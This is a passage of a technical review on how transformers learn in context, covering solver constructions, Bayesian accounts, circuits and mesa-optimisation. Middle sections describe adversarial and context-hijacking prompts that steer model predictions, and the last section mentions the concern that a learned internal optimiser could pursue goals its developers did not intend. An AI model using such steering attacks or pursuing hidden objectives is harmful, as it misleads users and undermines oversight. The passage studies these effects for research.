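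Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how the network generalises. Their results are evidence against any solver that treats all directions alike, but not against gradient descent with a learned preconditioner. Kwon and colleagues' linear attention layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and it too fails outside the training directions, because training gives its preconditioner no information about them. When the inputs are restricted, the network also never learns to encode the missing directions in its first linear map.

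Hill and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the network runs least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignores the rest, because the network's errors differed from that method's. But the network could still be running a solver on distorted data if it encodes the unfamiliar part badly instead of ignoring it.

The network's activations also differ between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. In the last layer, activations for familiar prompts vary mainly along the same two directions, while for unfamiliar prompts the main directions change from prompt to prompt. A statistical test based on this pattern accepted as familiar 94 per cent of prompts from the training subspace and 19 per cent of those from the perpendicular one. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted more than 90 per cent of both. Such a test could be used to flag unreliable predictions, but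 Hill and colleagues studied it mainly on synthetic regression.

### How much of the task space training must cover

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the training weight vectors span all ten dimensions but point in only some directions. Each vector w has length one and lies within an angle φ of a fixed vector. The researchers trained ten-layer transformers with different values of φ and tested them on weight vectors at all angles.

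When φ was below about 120°, the networks were accurate only on tasks within the training range. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all tasks, even those with w nearly opposite to the fixed vector. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

These angles make the result look more impressive than it is. In ten dimensions, most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so a range of 120° contains about 94 per cent of all directions, and 135° contains more than 99 per cent. The networks therefore generalised fully only when training left out few tasks. At 45°, which covers less than 1 per cent of directions, they still had some success outside the training range, and they also handled weight vectors with length less than one.

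### Misleading examples

The examples in a prompt can also be wrong. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues studied an adversary who alters some of the examples to steer the prediction towards a chosen value. In a single layer of linear attention, the prediction is a sum over the examples, so one sufficiently distorted example can outweigh all the others. Least squares doesn't discard outliers either, so this weakness doesn't set trained networks apart from standard solvers.

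Eight-layer softmax transformers were vulnerable too. Training them on altered prompts made them much more robust, even when an adversary altered more examples than in training, and usually caused little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

Anwar and colleagues also used altered prompts to compare algorithms. If two predictors compute the same function, a prompt that steers one should steer the other in the same way. Prompts designed against one-step gradient descent increased the softmax networks' errors but did not push their predictions to the chosen value. Prompts also transferred poorly between these networks and least squares. They transferred well between three-layer or six-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights, but poorly between larger networks, even though those networks were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts.

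So networks that agree on the training distribution can compute different functions on other inputs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the networks run different kinds of algorithm. Two gradient-based solvers with different step sizes, for instance, would also respond differently to a distorted example.

They found no consistent gain in robustness from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, did find one, but for a different problem, in which the misleading examples all have correct labels. Each example is similar to the query but lies just across the boundary between the two classes, so its label is the opposite of the query's.

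Li and colleagues model a linear transformer with L layers as L gradient steps that start from a stored guess, which reflects the average training task. The misleading examples pull the classifier away from this guess. In a deeper network, the best step size is smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/L. The bound on the error rate then falls as the following quantity rises:

(1 − a/L)ᴸ

Here a is proportional to the number of misleading examples. For a = 0.5, the quantity is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. Adding layers therefore helps in this model, but most of the benefit comes from the first few.

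Li and colleagues observed a similar trend in GPT-2. For one question, a true but misleading sentence changed the answer after 2 repetitions in the 12-layer version, 8 in the 24-layer version and 11 in the 36-layer version. These versions also differ in width, so depth may not be the only cause. This doesn't conflict with Anwar and colleagues' results, because their adversary tailors false examples to each network, while Li and colleagues' adversary only repeats correct ones.

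### Which departures are good statistics?

A network trained on a distribution of tasks should use that distribution, so some of its differences from a general solver are improvements, as with Shi and colleagues' hidden family of functions. Similarly, Goddard and colleagues found that with few examples in the prompt, their specialised networks were more accurate than least squares on tasks from the training range.

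This defence applies to the failures on unfamiliar directions and tasks, where the training loss doesn't reward accuracy, but not to the lack of precision. In Liu and colleagues' systems, 20 noiseless equations determine 5 unknowns, so the exact solution is the best possible answer whatever the training distribution. It is still the best answer when the targets are ten times larger, because such large solutions are extremely unlikely, but not impossible, under the Gaussian training distribution. And for φ = 15°, Goddard and colleagues' network did worse than least squares on long prompts from its own training range.

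These departures are plainly errors, but they add almost nothing to the training loss, because an error of 10⁻⁸ is tiny and solutions ten times the usual size almost never occur in training. Getting a more precise or more general solver therefore requires changing the training or the architecture.

### Exact multiplication and less noisy training

Liu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with BaseConv, a layer that multiplies one linear function of the tokens by another. A single BaseConv layer can copy, apply a linear map or multiply exactly. A 100-layer BaseConv network with weights set by hand ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But BaseConv networks trained directly on least-squares problems were no more precise than transformers.

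The researchers then simplified the task. Given a system Ax = b and a current estimate of x, the network had to output only the gradient, Aᵀ(Ax − b). Ordinary training stalled even here. Each training step uses a random batch of problems, and once the loss is tiny, the differences between batches outweigh the improvement they have in common. Two changes to the training solved this:

- The learning rate rises when the gradients from different batches point in different directions, and falls when they agree.
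- A running average smooths the optimiser's updates. This reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

With these changes, three-layer networks of BaseConv or linear attention computed the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. An ordinary program then used the network's output to update x and repeated this until x stopped changing. The final error was between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹².

The BaseConv network also lost 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer on larger targets. Linear attention did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged, possibly because three layers of it can produce polynomials of degree 27, compared with 8 for BaseConv. The gradient has only degree 3. A small unwanted term of high degree may have little effect in training but become huge when the inputs grow.

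These networks learned one step of a solver, while the loop and the step size came from outside the network. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to take up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. Deeper networks needed layer normalisation to train stably, but it increased the error more than 1,000-fold on the tasks with few steps. So Liu and colleagues could not train a network to carry out the whole solve precisely.

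### Layers with a solver built in

Another remedy is to build the solver into the layer, so that training only has to learn which systems to solve. The mesa-layer that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues introduced in 2023 works this way. At each token, every head uses ridge regression to fit a linear map from the keys of the tokens so far to their values. It then applies this map to the current query q. Let

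G = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ and H = Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ

Linear attention outputs Gq. The mesa-layer outputs Gq\*, where q\* is the solution of the linear system

(H + Λ) q\* = q

and Λ is the ridge penalty. In the two-example problem from earlier sections, the keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the values are 2 and 3, and the query is (1, 1). G is then (4, 3), H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and linear attention gives 7. With a negligible penalty, q\* is (0.25, 1), and the mesa-layer gives the correct answer, 4.

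On synthetic sequences from linear systems, a single mesa-layer predicted the next element better than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer also did better than seven-layer softmax transformers, including on nonlinear sequences.

The original layer's Sherman–Morrison updates require only a few extra matrix–vector products per token. But they rule out parallel training, and they become numerically unstable if old tokens gradually lose weight, a kind of forgetting that helps in language modelling. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) report that at 400 million parameters the original layer trained about ten times more slowly than their new version, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 23 per cent worse.

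The new version solves the system with the conjugate gradient method, which stays stable with forgetting. The expensive part of each iteration is the product of H and the search direction p:

Hp = Σ_i k_i ⟨k_i, p⟩

This sum has the same form as linear attention, so existing software can compute it for many tokens in parallel. With k iterations, the layer needs about k times as much computation as linear attention. Storing H adds less than 1 per cent to the model's memory use.

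The researchers trained networks with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, and MesaNet used 30 iterations per solve. It had lower perplexity than the earlier recurrent networks, which also compress the past into a fixed-size memory, and about the same perplexity as a transformer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, and its reasoning tasks are those that require a long context. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network that takes one gradient step per token instead of solving the system.

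| Network | Reasoning | Recall of facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The full solve brought modest gains over a single gradient step per token. The large gap in recall is probably due to memory. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, whereas MesaNet keeps only the matrices G and H, and solving the system exactly can't recover details they have lost.

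Some of the systems in the trained network were much harder to solve than others. In almost every layer, the condition number grew with the length of the text for one or two heads and stayed low for the rest. A fixed 30 iterations therefore wasted computation on the easy systems. When each solve stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the average fell to about nine iterations, and the network predicted text as well as before. Language modelling thus seems to need far less precision than Liu and colleagues aimed for.

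## What do the constructions show about in-context learning in general?

The constructions prove that a transformer can solve linear systems and some min-max problems from its prompt. On their own, they are weak evidence that in-context learning works this way, because researchers have found weights that implement a very wide range of procedures.

### Almost any procedure has a construction

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a transformer that works as a general-purpose computer. Its prompt contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad. The network runs in a loop, and each pass executes one instruction. It needs only one type of instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another, stores the result, and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or negative. Nine layers with two heads can execute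 this instruction, however long the program is. With 13 layers, a looped transformer can also invert a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent. Giannou and colleagues suggest that language models might contain similar subroutines, but they caution that they chose their transformer's weights in a way that has nothing in common with how language models get theirs.

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped network of 23 ReLU layers, without attention, can also work as a programmable computer. This ability therefore can't explain why transformers in particular are good at learning from prompts.

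In another kind of construction, the prompt contains the algorithm. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers of softmax attention with fixed weights can imitate any other attention head if the prompt includes that head's weight matrices. Changing the prompt can then replace one algorithm with another, as long as an attention head can carry out both. These prompts are very different from ordinary ones. Imitating a head with 20 × 20 matrices on 40 tokens takes 2,460 entries per token, 2,400 of which hold copies of the weights. The result shows how one could program a transformer through its prompt, but it doesn't explain how a transformer learns from examples, because a list of examples doesn't include a head's weight matrices.

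Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, use ordinary examples. They construct one network that can learn any function in a broad class, including functions for which gradient descent on the original problem might get stuck. The network's weights contain n fixed features, and every function in the class is close to a weighted sum of these features. The layers find the right sum for each prompt by solving a problem like the Lasso. The network therefore still runs an optimiser, but on a convex problem. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error is at most about

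√(1/N) + n/L + (log C)/n

where N is the number of examples, L the number of layers, and C a measure of how many different functions the class contains. If log C is 50, keeping each term at 0.1 takes 100 examples, 500 features and 5,000 layers, ignoring constants.

### What limits on size and depth add

Universality results let the network grow until it can handle the target, and they fail for a network of fixed size. In *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints*, Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen (2026) recall a standard fact about ReLU networks. For any limit on the number of weights, there is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that no network within the limit can approximate with a worst-case error below 1/2. Always answering 1/2 would already keep the error to at most 1/2. They note that the same argument applies to ReLU transformers with a fixed architecture.

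Limits on size and depth also let us compare a construction with a real network. For example, a 12-layer network that solves ill-conditioned systems accurately can't be taking one plain gradient step per layer. The lower bounds of Gatmiry and colleagues rule out more because they hold for every choice of weights in networks with linear or ReLU attention.

The size of a construction also affects how much training data a guarantee requires. Bai and colleagues consider the weights with the lowest loss on n training prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss of these weights exceeds the lowest possible for a network of that size by at most

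√(L²(MD² + DD′)/n)

where L is the number of layers, M the number of heads per layer, D the token width and D′ the width of the MLP blocks. A construction shows that the lowest possible loss is small, and this formula bounds the rest. If a construction needs twice as many layers, the same guarantee takes four times as many training prompts.

### Different algorithms with the same predictions

Two networks can make the same prediction after every step and still work differently, as the two basic constructions for gradient descent do. Von Oswald and colleagues' design stores the current errors in the labels, while Bai and colleagues' design stores the current weight vector in the tokens. With the same step size and no penalty, both give the same sequence of predictions on every prompt.

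An intervention can distinguish the two designs. In the two-example problem from earlier sections, the correct prediction is 4, and both designs predict 1.75 after the first step. Suppose we change the query token's stored estimate to raise its prediction to 2.75, then run the remaining layers. In the first design, later layers add corrections that depend only on the examples' labels, which haven't changed, so the extra 1 stays and the prediction tends to 5. In the second design, later layers recompute the errors from the altered weight vector, so the prediction still tends to 4.

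Researchers do something similar to trained networks with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt's forward pass into another's. Patching can show that a quantity affects the output, which a probe can't. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows that the identity of a prompt's task could be decoded from some positions where intervening did not change the model's behaviour.

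When two algorithms agree only on typical prompts, researchers can tell them apart by testing unusual prompts, without access to the activations. For instance, the softmax networks of Liu and colleagues differed from gradient descent when the targets were larger. Changing the dimension of the problem can also reveal differences between algorithms. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues compared least squares with an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier items similar to the current one and copies what came after them. When they increased the length of the sequence in proportion to its dimension, the error of the copying method rose with the dimension, while the error of least squares with a suitable penalty hardly changed.

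They also replaced individual softmax layers in trained networks with linear attention layers trained to give the same outputs. In high dimensions, this did little harm from the second layer on. An induction head needs sharply nonlinear attention to pick out the best match, so the result is evidence against induction heads in those layers. The first layer, which joins neighbouring tokens, could not be replaced with a linear one.

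### Several algorithms in one network

A single network may not use the same algorithm for every prompt. Bai and colleagues construct transformers that select an algorithm in two ways.

A transformer can choose between algorithms by testing the data before solving the problem. An attention layer with six heads can check whether all the labels are 0 or 1. The later layers then perform logistic regression if they are, or least squares if the labels vary continuously.

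The other way is to run several solvers and compare their results on held-out examples, for instance to choose a ridge penalty. Suppose each prompt's labels have one of K noise levels. The best possible prediction is then a mixture of K ridge regressions, in proportions that depend on the prompt in a complicated way. The constructed network doesn't compute these proportions, but its expected error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of examples. With two noise levels and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.09 times the constant. So nearly optimal predictions don't show that a network carries out the optimal calculation.

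Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5. With 20 examples, it came close to the best possible error at both levels, and did better overall than ridge regression with any single penalty. The network adapts to the noise, but it need not contain two separate solvers, because a single procedure that adjusts its penalty gradually could make similar predictions.

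### Averaging over the tasks seen in training

The Bayesian explanation of how transformers adapt to unknown smoothness is also a general account of in-context learning. It starts from the training tasks rather than a solver, and describes the network's prediction as a weighted average over those tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with a limited number of training tasks. Each task is a weight vector w_m, and all M of them are equally common. If the noise has variance σ², the best estimate for this distribution is

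w = Σ_m p_m w_m, with p_m proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − ⟨w_m, x_i⟩)² / 2σ²)

where the p_m sum to one. For example, suppose there is one input variable, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and σ² = 0.25. The prompt contains four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 5. The average is then almost exactly 3, and no further examples could raise it above 3. Ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer if w can be any number with a standard Gaussian distribution, gives 20/4.25, or about 4.7. New tasks therefore show which of the two a network resembles.

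Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression, with up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks' predictions matched the Bayesian average over those tasks. The networks did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and they began to solve new tasks much better than the Bayesian average.

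The researchers also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the Bayesian average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. The networks above the threshold did slightly worse on their training tasks than they could have, and this imperfection allowed them to solve new tasks.

More layers or wider tokens raised the threshold, and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered it. This is probably because ridge regression takes the same amount of computation however many tasks occurred in training, while calculating the Bayesian average directly requires comparing the prompt with every task. A larger network can make more of these comparisons before ridge regression becomes the easier option.

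Goddard and colleagues later trained 480 networks, varying the number of training tasks and the range of their directions. Some networks could solve only the tasks they had trained on, others could also solve new tasks within the same range, and the rest could solve tasks outside it. On tasks almost opposite to the centre of the training range, networks with a wide enough range did better than the best Bayesian estimator for their training distribution.

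### Do the solver and Bayesian accounts compete?

The two accounts partly answer different questions, since the Bayesian account describes which prediction the network makes and the solver account describes how the network computes it. For Gaussian tasks and noise, the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression, so a network that runs gradient descent or Newton's iteration to convergence fits both accounts. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues describe their own solver as fitting both, because minimising the squared error plus a suitable penalty finds the most probable parameters.

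The accounts do conflict when they imply different predictions. The results above the threshold contradict the claim that a network averages over its actual training tasks. The network could instead be averaging over a broader set of tasks, such as all Gaussian weight vectors. But if we choose that set after seeing the network's predictions, we can no longer use the account to predict how the network will handle a new task.

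The results below the threshold are a problem for the solver account, because those networks match an average over a short list of stored tasks, which doesn't require solving a linear system. So even for linear regression, whether a network behaves like a solver depends on the training distribution.

A network's errors could provide further evidence. A gradient solver with too few layers makes its largest errors along directions with small eigenvalues, where the exact Bayesian prediction may already be accurate. If the network's errors follow this pattern and shrink as depth increases, the Bayesian account alone doesn't explain them.

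### The claim that language models use gradient descent

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the idea of gradient descent to explain in-context learning in language models. They described it as "implicit finetuning", as if the examples in a prompt temporarily changed the model's weights.

The argument rests on an identity. If a linear layer with weight matrix W takes a gradient step on some examples, W changes by a sum of terms e_i x_iᵀ. Here x_i is the layer's input for example i, and e_i is an error signal. For a new input q, the layer then computes

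(W + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ) q = Wq + Σ_i e_i ⟨x_i, q⟩

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with values e_i, keys x_i and query q. Attention to the examples therefore has the same effect as changing W. But the identity holds for any values, even those in a layer with random weights, so the values need not be error signals and the change in W need not reduce any loss.

Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with real finetuning and reported that the two behaved similarly. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. They measured whether prompting and finetuning change a layer's attention output in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same and 0 means unrelated. Averaged over five datasets, the score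 was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. But for changes in the attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Deutch and colleagues concluded that untrained models do at least as well, which fits the attention output scores better than the attention weight scores.

They also found a flaw in the original measure, which rescaled the outputs to the same length before comparing them. This can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25 if they are large enough, compared with the trained model's average of 0.19.

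Another objection is that a layer's output in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, while the change to a layer in finetuning also depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a form of finetuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. Over six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention weights, which is still low. The objection doesn't apply to the regression constructions, because their gradient steps adjust a small linear model represented in the activations, not the transformer's own weights.

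In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that suitable weights exist for a given task from the claim that every pretrained language model uses gradient descent on every task. They give several arguments of varying strength against the second claim.

One objection is that the weights of real language models don't resemble those in the constructions. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are not. This is weak evidence, because rotating the tokens' coordinates would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the network computes.

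A better argument is based on the order of the examples. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged the examples in the prompt. They changed even more than those of models finetuned with order-sensitive optimisers. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent but not an approximate one, because causal attention makes the order matter even in some networks built to take gradient steps.

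Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples that they used in prompts, adjusting either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. They then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after finetuning. These agreed less than the tokens from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Finetuning also made poorer use of the examples. On a news classification task, it reached an accuracy of 42 per cent with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent. These results are strong evidence against implicit finetuning of the model's own weights, but much weaker evidence against a small model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network, and such a model might not correspond to any subset of the weights.

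### Circuits in language models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used interventions to find out which parts of a language model take part in in-context learning. They studied three models with three to four billion parameters each. In a typical prompt, pleasant sentences are labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence.

Researchers found that the models they studied use the prompt as a lookup table when classifying sentences. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. Other heads reduce the influence of the most recent label. The lookup also depends on a signal that some label has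 occurred more than once. Without this signal, the ninety heads attend mostly to the beginning of the prompt and favour no label.

Activation patching supports this description. The researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 into the original run. In Qwen3-4B, this reproduced 86 per cent of the swap's effect. When they instead replaced one sentence with one of the opposite class, copying only the keys at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced about 82 per cent of the effect. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference. The account is incomplete, though, because only about 60 per cent of the effect of changing the class passes through the heads that look up the labels.

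This lookup is a weighted average of labels. Dragutinović and colleagues also obtain such an average from one gradient step of a kernel classifier, so the lookup could still be called gradient descent in that narrow sense. But unlike an iterative solver, the circuit does not compare its predictions with the labels and correct the errors over several layers. A single lookup is enough when the two classes are clearly separated.

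Other tasks depend on knowledge in the weights. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues studied five tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models, including naming a country's capital. The answer can't be worked out from the capitals of other countries, so the model can only use the examples to identify the task.

Bakalova and colleagues first restricted the models so that information could pass only from each example's input to its output, and from there to the end of the prompt. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, kept at least 85 per cent of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 per cent on naming capital cities and on capitalising words. When they also let information pass between the examples, it kept at least 90 per cent on every task with ten examples. In the last step, they could substitute activations from other valid examples of the same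 task with no loss of accuracy, so this step passes on the task rather than the particular words. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, although the experiments don't test whether it weighs possible tasks by Bayes' rule.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines a different mechanism, which handles rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. Some attention heads turn tokens into variables, others continue the pattern of variables, and a third group finds the token that the next variable stands for.

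Language models thus seem to use several mechanisms, depending on the task. None of these three studies tested numerical regression, where an iterative solver would be most useful, and their models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Optimisers inside trained networks

Training is itself a form of optimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues propose that training can create a second optimiser, which runs in the forward pass. They call this mesa-optimisation, a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues. In their account, the network uses the sequence so far, s₁, …, s_t, to fit a temporary linear model Φ by reducing

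½ Σ_i ‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs of neighbouring elements seen so far. Φ exists only in the activations, so it starts afresh with every prompt.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues tested this on networks trained to predict the next element of sequences from random linear systems. One layer of linear attention learned to take a gradient step almost exactly. With six layers, the trained weights could be described by 16 numbers per head and layer instead of 3,200, with almost no loss of accuracy. In seven-layer softmax transformers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of their constructed solver, which they had tuned to predict well rather than to match the network. The evidence for the softmax networks is weaker because it comes from predictions and probes rather than the weights. The researchers call their networks a toy model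 of mesa-optimisation and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

They also gave the trained networks regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The error fell with more examples, although the networks had never trained on such prompts. But it stayed higher than necessary because the first layer joins every pair of neighbouring tokens, so it pairs y₁ with the unrelated x₂ as well as x₁ with y₁. The internal optimiser then fits the false pairs along with the real ones. Putting a trained separator token between the examples improved the results considerably.

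In this case, the loss that the network minimises internally is the wrong one for the task. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a more serious mismatch, in which a learned optimiser pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it for. The regression networks don't show this. They fit the numbers in Φ to data already in the prompt, much as a spreadsheet fits a line. To pursue a goal in the world, a network would also have to represent what its outputs cause and select them for their effects. The game-playing transformers come closer, because their outputs are moves that affect later rewards. But in the constructions, those rewards belong to the game recorded in the prompt, and the network computes its strategy from them by a fixed calculation.
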